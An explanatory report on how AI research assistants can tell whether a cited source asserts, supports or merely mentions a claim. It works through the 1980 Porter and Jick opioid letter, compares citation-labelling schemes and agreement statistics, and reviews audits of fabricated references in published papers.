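# How AI research assistants should distinguish citing evidence from endorsing it

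## What a citation tells the reader and what it leaves open

A citation links a statement to a source. AI research assistants, which search the literature and write about it at a user's request, cite sources much as scholars do. For example, one might write "Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" with a footnote to a letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of January 1980.

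A reader can take that footnote in several ways. Porter and Jick may have counted addicted patients and found few, or they may have remarked in passing, on somebody else's authority, that addiction is rare. The assistant may be offering the letter as its reason for accepting the statement, or merely reporting what two people wrote in 1980. The footnote could even lead to a paper that argues the opposite, included because it covers the subject at length. The form of the sentence is the same in every case. Human authors cite for just as many reasons. *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations* (Kunnath, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2021) notes that Garfield listed 15 of them in 1965, including "paying homage to pioneers" and providing background reading. It also describes a 1975 study in which Moravcsik and Murugesan judged 40% of 575 references from 30 articles to be perfunctory.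 The sample is small and old, but it gives some idea of how often a reference adds nothing to the argument.

### Four questions behind one footnote

The claim is the one checkable statement in the assistant's text that the footnote is attached to. The footnote leaves four things about the claim unsettled.

- Do the source's authors assert the claim, or do they only report that someone else holds it?
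- Does the evidence in the source support the claim?
- How have later papers treated the source?
- What does the assistant itself conclude?

A reader can tell from a source's wording whether its authors assert a claim, and can more or less judge from its methods and results whether the evidence supports it. The reader has to open other papers to learn how the field received the source, and those papers may be wrong about it. The assistant's own conclusion isn't in the literature, so a reader can know it only if the assistant states it. The assistant endorses a claim when it says that the claim is true or that the evidence for it is good, but not when it only reports what a source's authors wrote.

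Whether a source asserts a claim, whether its data support the claim, and whether later papers affirm it are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. Authors assert things for which they give no data. A table of results can support a claim that its authors never thought to make. Hundreds of papers may affirm a finding that an attentive reader would doubt after briefly reading the original, as happened with Porter and Jick.

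### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

The letter is five sentences long. Porter and Jick examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 received at least one narcotic, and found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. That is about one case for every 3,000 patients who received the drugs. They concluded that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction", and they were writing about narcotics used in hospitals. Their title, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, leaves out both the hospital setting and the condition that patients had no history of addiction.

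So the letter did make a claim, though a narrower one than the sentence in the footnoted example. Its evidence may not support even that claim. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* points out that the letter contains no description of methods, no doses and no limitations. David Juurlink of the University of Toronto told reporters, in a story carried by CBS News, that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including cases that came to light after discharge. The letter also has no data on people who take opioids for months at home for a bad back. Jick agreed, telling the Associated Press that the letter concerned short hospital use and had no bearing on long-term outpatients.

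Juurlink was one of five Canadian researchers who studied how the letter had been cited. In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) collected every citation they could find up to March 30, 2017. They found 608, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other stand-alone letters published in the journal in the same weeks. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter's conclusions, using eight categories that included "affirmational", "negational" and "perfunctory", as listed in Becker Medical Library's *Scholarly Publishing Round-up July 2017* (2017).

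Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half, must have done both, citing the letter as evidence while omitting the fact that most restricts it. Citations rose substantially after OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, came on the market in 1995. Affirming citations had become much less common by the last years of the count.

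Some citing sentences claimed far more than the letter did. One from 1998 described a group of pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". Another, from 2001, counted the letter among "solid data". A 2014 example is more instructive because its numbers are right. In a discussion of morphine for cancer patients, it stated that medical opioid addiction is very rare and that only four of Porter and Jick's 11,882 cases showed dependency. A checker who compared the figures with the original would have passed it. The error is in generalizing from hospital patients, over an unstated period, to all medical opioid use, and a checker would have to examine the evidence separately from the wording to see it. Even CBS News, reporting on the misuse of the letter, wrongly said that nearly 40,000 patients had received the drugs, when that was the number whose files Porter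 and Jick had examined.

An assistant answering a doctor's question in the late 1990s would have reported that the rarity of addiction was well established if it had judged the evidence by the number of affirming papers. But citing the letter adds no patients to its data. The 439 affirmations show only that many authors accepted the claim or found it convenient. A tool that doesn't separate how a source was received from the evidence it contains will repeat the field's mistakes.

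In 2017 the journal's editors placed a note above the letter that addressed only how it had been cited. The note warned readers, "for reasons of public health", that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare with opioid therapy. Retraction Watch, in *NEJM issues unusual warning for readers about 1980 letter on opioid addiction*, said it had never seen this type of editor's note before and observed that the journal was not commenting on the letter's merits. The editors did not retract the letter, so an assistant that looked only for retractions would find no problem, and one that read the note as a verdict on Porter and Jick's data would misreport the editors. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's top editor, did judge the claim, but in his own remarks to reporters rather than in the note. He said that people had used the letter to suggest that patients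 would not become addicted to opioids they received in a hospital, and that "we know that not to be true".

Commentators disagree about how much damage the citations did. Leung and colleagues wrote that they believe the pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' concerns. Juurlink thought it "difficult to overstate" the letter's role. Becker and Fiellin, in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (*BMJ*, 2017), thought the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on clinical care, and saw its use as typical of how drug companies and others exerted influence. The journalists' association likewise conceded that much of the blame is supposition. A citation count cannot settle the question because it doesn't record what any doctor prescribed or why.

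Company files show more clearly how people used the letter. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of documents made public through litigation and found 3,666 that cited one or more of 15 scientific articles in support of five inaccurate claims about opioids. Porter and Jick's letter was one of five articles cited for the claim that prescription opioids are "rarely" addictive, which supports Becker and Fiellin's doubt that the letter had its effect alone. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales force a template reply to worried doctors that cited the letter and misstated how long the patients had been on the drugs. The archive also holds an amendment to a drug application for Roxicodone tablets, another opioid product, in which the applicant listed the letter among the references but never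 discussed it in the text, so no reader could tell what the reference was for. Gupta and colleagues argue that the mere presence of such listings made the application seem scientifically valid.

Authors can also make the opposite mistake and cite a critic as an ally. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) read 613 articles that cited three well-known critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the 468 that affirmed it, 404 cited the critique as if it agreed with them. Many did so only by implication, citing the critique in a passage on how to avoid the effect, so a stricter reader might count fewer. Letrud and Hernes also allow that readers whom the critiques persuaded may have stopped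 mentioning the effect, which would leave them out of the count. Still, an assistant that relied on the citing sentences without opening the critiques would in most cases have concluded that they supported the effect.

### How an AI research assistant works, and who uses it

An AI research assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it, with access to a search engine and a page reader. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal version with three actions. The model can search, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text; fetch, which returns the content of one page; or stop. It alternates between searching and fetching until it chooses to stop, then writes from the documents it has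 gathered. A system that does this over many sources and produces a long cited report is called a deep research agent. Some designs divide the work among several agents. In the design described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents pick snippets out of the retrieved documents and tag each with an identifier for its source, aggregator agents compile the snippets into short reports, and a writer agent composes the final text with its citations. The writer therefore works from reports compiled from snippets rather than from the original pages. If a reader agent copied Porter and Jick's four cases but left out the word "hospitalized", the writer could not restore it without going back to the letter.

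Yu and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in the working logs of two deep research agents, 100 tasks each. They used a language model, GPT-5, as the judge, with categories they had developed by reading a sample of the logs by hand. The judge found material with little or no basis in the retrieved sources in the reports for 25 of one agent's tasks and 80 of the other's, typically where the agent had filled a gap from the model's own memory. It found neglected contradictions between sources, or undue reliance on a few of them, in 10 and 23 tasks respectively. The agent with the lower figures also ran on GPT-5, so the judge was assessing output from its own model. Both agents' underlying models are now well behind the best, and the rates may not hold for current systems. The kinds of error are more useful than the rates, because each can leave a sentence with a citation that looks correct.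 *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of AI in research, found the tools strong on structured tasks that retrieval can ground and fragile where the work calls for scientific judgement. If that is right, an assistant will probably be better at reporting what a source's authors assert than at judging whether their evidence is good.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to discover when they do not. Alignment researchers use AI research assistants because they cannot read everything, and because much of their literature is outside journals, in preprints, company reports and forum posts, and changes from month to month. Citations that look alike may link to an experiment on a single model, a formal argument or a guess about systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher who mistakes the guess for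 a finding may plan a safety test around it. Most measurements of how often citations are wrong come from biomedicine, computational linguistics and general web research, and those rates may not apply to alignment research.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Those measurements use a few statistics, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an assistant cites 100 sources, one for each of 100 claims, and marks whether each source supports its claim. A careful human reader then marks the same sources without seeing the assistant's marks.

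| | Reader: supports | Reader: does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: supports | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Assistant: does not support | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on 88 sources. Precision is the share of the assistant's marks of a given kind that are right. For "supports", it is 76 out of 84, or 0.90. Recall is the share of the true cases that the assistant found, here 76 out of 80, or 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. For "supports", it is 0.93.

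The same assistant does much worse on "does not support". Its precision is 12 out of 16 (0.75), its recall is 12 out of 20 (0.60), and its F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the classes, (0.93 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.80, so it gives the rare class the same weight as the common one.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of marks agree beyond what chance would produce. The assistant marks 84% of sources as supporting and the reader 80%. If each assigned marks at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704 of the sources. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the maximum possible difference, which gives (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers often also report kappa for two human readers, since a program can hardly be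 expected to match readers who disagree with each other. Kunnath and colleagues note that agreement between human annotators falls substantially as the categories become finer.

The choice of measure matters because the classes are so uneven. An assistant that marked all 100 sources as supporting, without opening any, would be right 80 times and score an F1 of 0.89 on "supports", but its macro-F1 would be 0.44 and its kappa zero. Collections of citations that researchers have labelled by purpose are also uneven. Most entries are background or neutral mentions, and Kunnath and colleagues report that programs trained on these collections often miss the rarer kinds, which matter more.

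## Choosing the labels and what each one refers to

Researchers have sorted citations into kinds since the 1960s. Most of their schemes record an author's purpose in citing a paper, such as borrowing a method or filling in background. Others record whether one text gives evidence for or against a statement in another. An AI research assistant needs evidence labels for its footnotes, but most collections of labelled citations record purpose. Words such as "support" appear in both kinds of scheme with different meanings.

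### Labels for an author's purpose

The Citation Typing Ontology (CiTO), a machine-readable vocabulary for describing references, has the longest list. Shotton's *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (2010) set out 23 relations between a citing work and a cited one. Ten are factual, such as "uses data from" and "shares authors with". The other thirteen are rhetorical, and Shotton divided them into positive ("confirms", "extends"), negative ("refutes", "qualifies") and neutral ("discusses", "reviews"). A single reference can carry several relations. The list has since grown to more than 40 and now includes "ridicules" and "plagiarizes" (SPAR Ontologies, *Object Properties*).

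Most of the relations come with an example sentence, and some of the examples don't clearly separate evidence from endorsement. In the example for "supports", an author writes that they support Galileo's statement that the Earth moves, but offers no evidence. The example for "agrees with" is almost the same, with an author who shares Galileo's opinion. Yet in the wording that *class citationact* reproduces, "supports" means that the citing work provides "intellectual or factual support" for statements in the cited one. An astronomer with new measurements and a reader who simply agrees with Galileo could both use the label, and someone who saw only the label couldn't tell which of them had evidence.

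Other researchers wanted a shorter list that several people could apply consistently. *An annotation scheme for citation function* (Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, 2006) adapts 13 categories that Ina Spiegel-Rösing drew up in 1977 into 12 labels for papers in computational linguistics. One label marks a weakness in the cited work, four mark contrasts, six are positive and one is neutral. Most of the positive labels cover cases where the author uses a tool or dataset as it is, adapts it, or starts from it. Annotators could assign a label only where the author's wording signalled it, with a phrase such as "better" or "used by us", and they could not draw on their own knowledge of the field. This rule stops annotators from guessing at motives, but it also means that the neutral label covers every citation whose purpose the author left unstated.

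Later collections have fewer classes. ACL-ARC, a set of 1,941 citations from 186 computational linguistics papers, has six: background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work. In *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019) thought that motivation, extension and future work could all count as background. Their collection, SciCite, has 11,020 citations from computer science and medicine in three classes. "Background information" citations give context, "method" citations are for a method, tool, approach or dataset that the citing paper uses, and "result comparison" citations compare the citing paper's findings with those of other work.

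The label "result comparison" doesn't show whether the results agreed. Both examples Cohan and colleagues give are agreements, but a failed replication would get the same label. An assistant that wants to know whether a finding held up would have to reread the citing sentence.

In *Semantically Orthogonal Framework for Citation Classification*, Duan and Tan (2026) object that the earlier schemes mix up why an author cites a work with which part of the work they cite. CiTO has separate relations for using a paper's method, its data and its conclusions, so the list grows with every new kind of object. SciCite has too few labels, so any citation that concerns neither a method nor a comparison of results is labelled background. Duan and Tan also point out that ACL-ARC's classes change perspective, since "uses" describes what the citing author does and "background" describes what the cited work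 provides.

Their alternative, SOFT, gives each citation two labels. The content label records whether the author refers to something the cited researchers did ("performed work"), something they found ("discovery") or something others can reuse, such as a dataset or a program ("produced resource"). The intent label has seven values, for citations that give context, point to an open problem, criticise the work, justify a design choice by it, use it, modify it, or compare the author's own results with it. A citation of a language model as a resource gets the content label "produced resource", and its intent label is "contextualize" if the paper names the model without running it and "use" if the paper runs it.

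The split is useful to an assistant because an author who uses a team's dataset says very little about the team's conclusions. In alignment research, a test for deceptive behaviour could collect hundreds of citations from people who ran it on their own models and never considered whether the original finding was right. SOFT would separate those citations from citations of the finding, but it would not separate a successful replication from a failed one, because both involve comparing results with a discovery and so get the same pair of labels.

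### Labels for evidence

scite, a commercial service that shows how later papers cite a given article, has three labels for a citing sentence. The sentence is "supporting" if its authors report evidence in favour of the cited work, "contrasting" if they report evidence against it, and "mentioning" otherwise. People who build automatic fact-checkers also use three labels, "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", but they apply them to a passage and a claim that somebody wants to check. The checker has no interest in why anyone cited the passage, and perhaps nobody ever did.

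"Not enough information" covers two situations that an assistant should distinguish. A review article may repeat the claim that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, citing Porter and Jick but offering no data of its own. Another article may discuss how opioids affect breathing and never mention addiction. Neither article settles the claim, but a reader can follow the review's citation back to the 1980 letter, whereas citing the article on breathing is a mistake. The fact-checkers' labels also omit sources that support only part of a claim, so this report uses five labels to cover these cases.

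- Supports: the source gives evidence or argument that the claim is true.
- Partial support: the source supports only some of the claim, or a narrower version of it.
- Contradicts: the source gives evidence or argument that the claim is false.
- Mentions: the source discusses or repeats the claim without giving evidence for or against it.
- Silent: the source does not address the claim at all.

Each of these labels applies to one claim and one source. Porter and Jick's letter supports the statement that they found four documented cases of addiction in their files. It gives at most partial support to the statement that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and it contains nothing about breathing. A single label for the whole letter could not show these differences, and CiTO's relations link whole works.

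### One sentence under seven schemes

Teufel and colleagues illustrate their scheme with real sentences, including one in which researchers report that a program called SVM Light did better than other learning algorithms in all their experiments, "which confirms Yang and Liu's (1999) results for SVMs fed with Reuters data".

A support vector machine (SVM) is a method of sorting items into classes, and the Reuters data are news stories. Teufel and colleagues labeled the sentence themselves, and the other labels below follow from each scheme's definitions.

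| Scheme | Label | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| CiTO | confirms | The citing authors confirm a statement in the cited work |
| Teufel and colleagues | support | The two works are compatible or support each other |
| ACL-ARC | compares or contrasts | The citing authors make a comparison |
| SciCite | result comparison | The comparison concerns results |
| SOFT | evaluate against; discovery | The authors compare their results with a finding |
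| scite | supporting | The citing authors have evidence that agrees with the cited work |
| Fact-checking | none yet | A checker first needs a claim and the text of the 1999 paper |

Suppose an assistant writes that SVMs sort Reuters stories better than other methods do, and cites Yang and Liu. It cannot take the label for its footnote from any of the first six rows. The later paper's sentence shows that later researchers thought their results agreed with Yang and Liu's, but the assistant has to open the 1999 paper to see which methods Yang and Liu compared and how much better the SVMs did. The assistant could also cite the later paper, which reports its own experiments, but would then have to check those.

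### Which paper supports which

Scite labels a citation "supporting" when the citing paper provides evidence for the paper it cites. An assistant that marks its own footnote "supports" uses the word in the opposite direction, to say that the cited paper backs the assistant's text.

Shotton, who wrote CiTO, ran into this problem in 2010 while trying to reconcile it with SWAN, another vocabulary for describing scientific discussion. In an exchange preserved in W3C's *Relationships*, he explained that CiTO's relations always run from the citing work to the cited work, so "supports" means that the citing paper supports the cited one. Despite the similar wording, SWAN's "cites as supporting evidence" means that the cited work supports the citing one, and its equivalent in CiTO is "obtains support from". SWAN also had a relation for a cited work that supplies evidence against the text citing it,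 which CiTO lacked at that time. An assistant needs that label when it cites a paper that contradicts its claim.

Spiegel-Rösing had one category for a cited source that substantiates a statement in the citing text, and another for citing results that substantiate the cited source. Teufel and colleagues merged the two into a single label, "support", in their 12-label scheme. Annotators found it the hardest label to tell from the rest, with a kappa of 0.27, though only about 1% of the 548 citations had it, so the figure is based on only a handful of cases. Teufel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to differing ideas of what "mutual support" between two theories means, and merging the two categories probably added to it.

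The direction of support can change even when the label names stay the same. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its three labels on scite's, but it counts a citation as supporting when the earlier work provides data, a technique or a result that fits the citing paper's own argument or method. The hundreds of articles that relied on Porter and Jick's letter made supporting citations under that definition, but under scite's most of them would only be mentioning it, unless they reported new data on addiction. An assistant can avoid the confusion by writing whole phrases, such as "this source supports the claim" for a footnote and "later studies support this source" for the source's reception.

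### How definitions change the counts

scite's developers estimated that 0.8% of citation statements are contrasting. Liu and colleagues found 19% in papers from three conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, along with 21% supporting and 60% mentioning. Out of 1,000 citations, that is 8 contrasting in one case and 190 in the other.

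Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as a contrast. Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting if it refers to a contradictory finding, a competing approach, or a baseline, which is an existing method that the authors try to beat. NLP papers contain many baselines. For example, Teufel and colleagues quote a sentence that compares a new program's accuracy of 96.7% with the 96.6% that Ratnaparkhi reported in 1996, without disputing Ratnaparkhi's figure. The field matters too, since scite covers many disciplines in which authors rarely compete on a shared test. Liu and colleagues' shares are also approximate, because they assigned the labels with a language model that agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.60.

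Other counts fall in between. In the table below, the counts for Jochim and Schütze (2012), Abu-Jbara and colleagues (2013) and Munkhdalai and colleagues (2016) come from the survey by Kunnath and colleagues.

| Count | Field | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| scite's estimate | many fields | 0.8% | Evidence against the cited work |
| Teufel and colleagues | computational linguistics | 4.1% | Stated weaknesses and unfavourable comparisons |
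| Munkhdalai and colleagues | biomedicine | 4.8% | "Negational" citations |
| Jochim and Schütze | computational linguistics | 8.6% | "Negational" citations, with no neutral option |
| Abu-Jbara and colleagues | computational linguistics | 12% | A negative attitude to the cited work |
| ACL-ARC | computational linguistics | 18% | Any comparison or contrast |
| Liu and colleagues | NLP | 19% | Contradictions, rival approaches and baselines |

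Teufel and colleagues classed 4.1% of citations as negative, but a definition that included their neutral contrasts would raise that share to 11.7%. The share labelled positive varies even more between studies. Jochim and Schütze's annotators had to label every citation either confirmative or negational, and they labelled 91.4% confirmative. Abu-Jbara and colleagues, who worked in the same field but allowed a neutral label, found 30% positive. In Spiegel-Rösing's study, 80% of 2,309 citations fell into the category for sources that substantiate a statement, but that category also included sources that only point to further information.

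A user therefore learns little from "only 1% of citations dispute this paper" unless the assistant also explains what it counted as a dispute and what rate is usual in the field. A rate of 1% would be ordinary under scite's definition but strikingly low under Liu and colleagues' definition.

### Few labels or many

Giving people fewer labels to choose from may not make them agree much more often. In the study by Teufel and colleagues, the three annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 with all 12 labels, 0.76 when these were merged into four groups, and 0.75 when they were merged into positive, negative and neutral. Most disagreements were over whether a citation deserved an informative label or the neutral one, and merging the informative labels does not remove those. The two annotators with the highest agreement confused a positive citation with a negative one only once.

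Criticism was harder to recognise. Kappa was 0.52 for stated weaknesses and 0.46 for unfavourable comparisons, with each label measured against all the others combined. Authors tend to mix criticism with praise. One paper called hidden Markov models "a powerful statistical approach" and then said it was unclear how they could recognise the units that interest phonologists. However many labels they have, some readers will see a weakness there and others a polite description.

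Cohan and colleagues report that a trained annotator relabelled 100 sentences with SciCite's three classes and agreed with the paid online workers on 86% of them. That figure includes agreement by chance, which is considerable when 58% of the citations are background, so it doesn't show that SciCite's labels are more reliable than a scheme with a kappa of 0.72. Cohan and colleagues also discarded sentences on which the workers' agreement was low, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

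Duan and Tan compared three schemes, ACL-ARC's, SciCite's and SOFT, on the same papers. At least three graduate students in computational linguistics relabelled each ACL-ARC citation under SOFT and settled their disagreements by discussion. Four open language models then labelled the citations under each scheme. The table gives the range of kappas between each model and the human labels, and between pairs of models.

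| Scheme | Number of labels | Model and human labels | Model and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 6 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SciCite | 3 | 0.39–0.46 | 0.64–0.72 |
| SOFT, content | 3 | 0.49–0.59 | 0.54–0.62 |
| SOFT, intent | 7 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.59–0.63 |

With SciCite's three labels, the models agreed well with each other but rather poorly with people, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking against human labels. The models agreed most with the human labels when they used SOFT's seven intents, even though that was the longest list. Duan and Tan conclude that clear definitions matter more than a small number of classes.

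Duan and Tan may be right, but their comparison favours SOFT. The students made new labels for SOFT after correcting errors in the text and discussing the hard cases, while the ACL-ARC labels were years old. For SciCite, Duan and Tan converted the ACL-ARC labels by rule, so nobody had labelled these citations under SciCite's own definitions. The conversion sent every "extends" to background, although an author who extends a method is arguably also using it. Some of SOFT's advantage may therefore come from better labelling rather than from the scheme itself. Duan and Tan also don't report agreement between annotators, because annotators joined and left during the work, and they note that the original ACL-ARC release didn't report it either.

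A further test applied a model trained on the computational linguistics papers to 264 citations from a collection that spans 19 fields. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.56 on SOFT's intents, from 0.62 to 0.23 on SciCite's classes, and from 0.51 to 0.49 on ACL-ARC's classes. The model still scored highest on SOFT's intents, but its score fell least on ACL-ARC's classes.

A short list still seems better for the labels that readers see. Readers can remember five labels, and having 40 wouldn't make it easier to avoid the most damaging mistake, which is taking a source that contradicts the claim for one that supports it. The finer purpose labels are more useful for the assistant's internal work, where it has to separate later papers that tested a finding from those that only reused a dataset. Details that don't fit a label, such as the kind of patient or model a study covered, can go in a note.

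### A record for each citation

A minimal record of a citation can combine parts of these schemes. The one proposed here, which is not a published standard, has seven fields: the claim, the version of the source, the passage, the relation between passage and claim, the scope of the evidence, the source's later reception, and the assistant's own judgement with a reason. The version matters because a preprint and the published article may differ. For this purpose, CiTO borrowed a distinction from library cataloguing that treats a draft, a preprint and a journal article as separate "expressions" of one work. The relation field takes one of the five evidence labels. The reception field records how later papers cite the source, as scite does.

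One example is the question of how many labels to use. Kunnath and colleagues say that annotators agree substantially less on finer categories, citing Teufel and colleagues and two other papers. An assistant might repeat this claim and cite only Teufel and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agreement between annotators falls substantially as citation labels become finer. |
| Source version | Teufel and colleagues, 2006, copy on the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's website |
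| Passage | Results of the human annotation: merging 12 labels into four "only raised kappa to 0.76", from 0.72. |
| Relation | Partial support. Agreement was lower with finer labels, but only slightly. |
| Scope | 548 citations in 26 computational linguistics papers. The three annotators had developed the scheme, and the labels were merged afterwards, so nobody annotated with a shorter list. |
| Later reception | Kunnath and colleagues (2021) cite it for a substantial fall. No wider search made. |
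| Own judgement | Not endorsed on this evidence. The largest difference is 0.04, and the other two papers still need checking. |

The relation and the judgement are separate fields because they can differ. If the other two papers showed a large fall, the assistant could endorse the claim but would still have to mark this source as partial support. The record also does not show that Kunnath and colleagues were simply wrong. They say in the same sentence that annotators struggle to choose between overlapping categories, and Teufel and colleagues do report that, for instance between work that an author uses and work that an author starts from. If the assistant had entered the whole sentence as one claim, a single label would have had to cover both the half that the source supports and the half that it barely supports.

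## Confirming that the cited source exists

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist, giving a plausible title, the names of real researchers and a well-formed identifier. Many researchers call these fabricated citations "hallucinated". An assistant has to confirm that a source exists before it can judge anything else about it. This can be difficult because a garbled title or a mistyped identifier can make a citation to a real work look fabricated.

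### Checking one reference

The assistant can look up the reference's identifier, match its title and authors against a database, open the document, and check its version and retraction status. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers along with the title. A working DOI shows only that some work has that code, so the assistant must compare the registered title with the cited one. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked 9,281 references from 50 survey papers on language models and found 30 real works cited with an identifier that belonged to a different work.

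If the identifier is missing or wrong, the assistant can search databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. Cited titles often differ slightly from the record, so İlter scored their similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one title into the other. İlter counted a similarity of at least 85% as a match only if every substantive word in the cited title had a close counterpart in the record. Without that condition, two titles that differ in one key term could pass as the same paper. For references still in doubt, İlter compared the surnames of the first three authors.

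A fabricated reference can pass all of these checks. İlter found 13 fabricated references, nine of which combined pieces of real publications. One gave the correct identifier for the paper on Self-Refine, a method for improving a model's answers, but listed made-up authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A check that only looked up the identifier would have confirmed the reference. Automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine. For five others, the altered title no longer led to the real work, so there was no author list to compare. The assistant therefore needs to open the document and compare its first page with the whole reference. Even if they match, that doesn't show that the paper supports the claim.

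İlter's own paper shows why the version matters. Version 1, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced. Version 2, from November, puts the fabrication rate at 0.14% and withdraws the earlier figure, so an assistant that cites the paper for 17% would be citing a real source for a claim its author no longer makes.

A retracted paper still exists, so the assistant should record it as retracted rather than fabricated. Publishers usually leave such papers online with a notice, and Crossref distributes a database of retractions. The assistant should also look for corrections and for editors' notes like the one on Porter and Jick's letter.

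### Fabricated citations in published papers

In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

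They estimated how many of the unmatched references were fabricated, without identifying which ones. Some titles had always failed to match, because of formatting faults or because no database listed the work. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, so they treated the earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the increase as fabrication. If 1.0% of titles had failed to match before 2023 and 1.4% failed later, for instance, they would estimate that 0.4% of the later titles were fabricated. The estimate assumes that nothing else made titles harder to match after 2022, and it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors.

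By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN were fabricated. The total of 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025 is extrapolated from the trend up to August.

Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, in papers by small teams, and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Authors who cited non-existent works also tended to have fewer earlier publications. Fabrications usually made up a small share of a paper's references. The share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An otherwise sound bibliography is therefore weak evidence that any one entry is real. A famous name is also weak evidence, because fabricated references that named real researchers disproportionately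 named prolific and highly cited ones.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators. The moderators weren't auditing reference lists, and probably had other reasons for rejecting most of the papers they did stop. Journals missed an even larger share. Among the fabricated citations in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% were still there in the published version.

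Fabricated references then get into the tools people use to check references. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these listings that match no real publication. Their own method accepted a title as valid if several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted a fabricated title that authors had copied often enough. An assistant should not treat a listing based only on citations as confirmation that the work exists.

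### The *Lancet* letter and its unit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published a separate audit, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers", as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers, all of those with a PubMed identifier, the number assigned to each article in PubMed. They compared each cited title with the record for its identifier, filtered the mismatches with fixed rules and a language model, and searched four databases for the remaining titles. They classed a title found under another identifier as a reference error and a title found nowhere as a fabrication. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

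The letter reports a rise from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. This rate is easy to mistake for a share of papers or of references. In early 2026, one in 277 papers, or about 36 per 10,000, had at least one fabricated reference, so the affected papers averaged about 1.6 each. The audit covered about 39 references per paper, so only about 1.4 per 10,000 references were fabricated.

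The size of the increase also depends on the unit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) leads with a 12-fold rise in fabricated references per paper from 2023 to late 2025. The share of papers affected grew about sixfold between 2023 and 2025 as a whole, from one in 2,828 to one in 458, and about tenfold by early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. These rates probably count affected papers rather than fabricated references, because the whole sample had 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

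Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is equivalent to 27 fabricated citations per 10,000 references in August 2025, about 20 times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found late that year. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, which may include many of the fabrications. They found that 91% of their flags were correct but did not measure how many fabrications they missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may include some real works that databases had not yet listed. The true rate is probably between the two.

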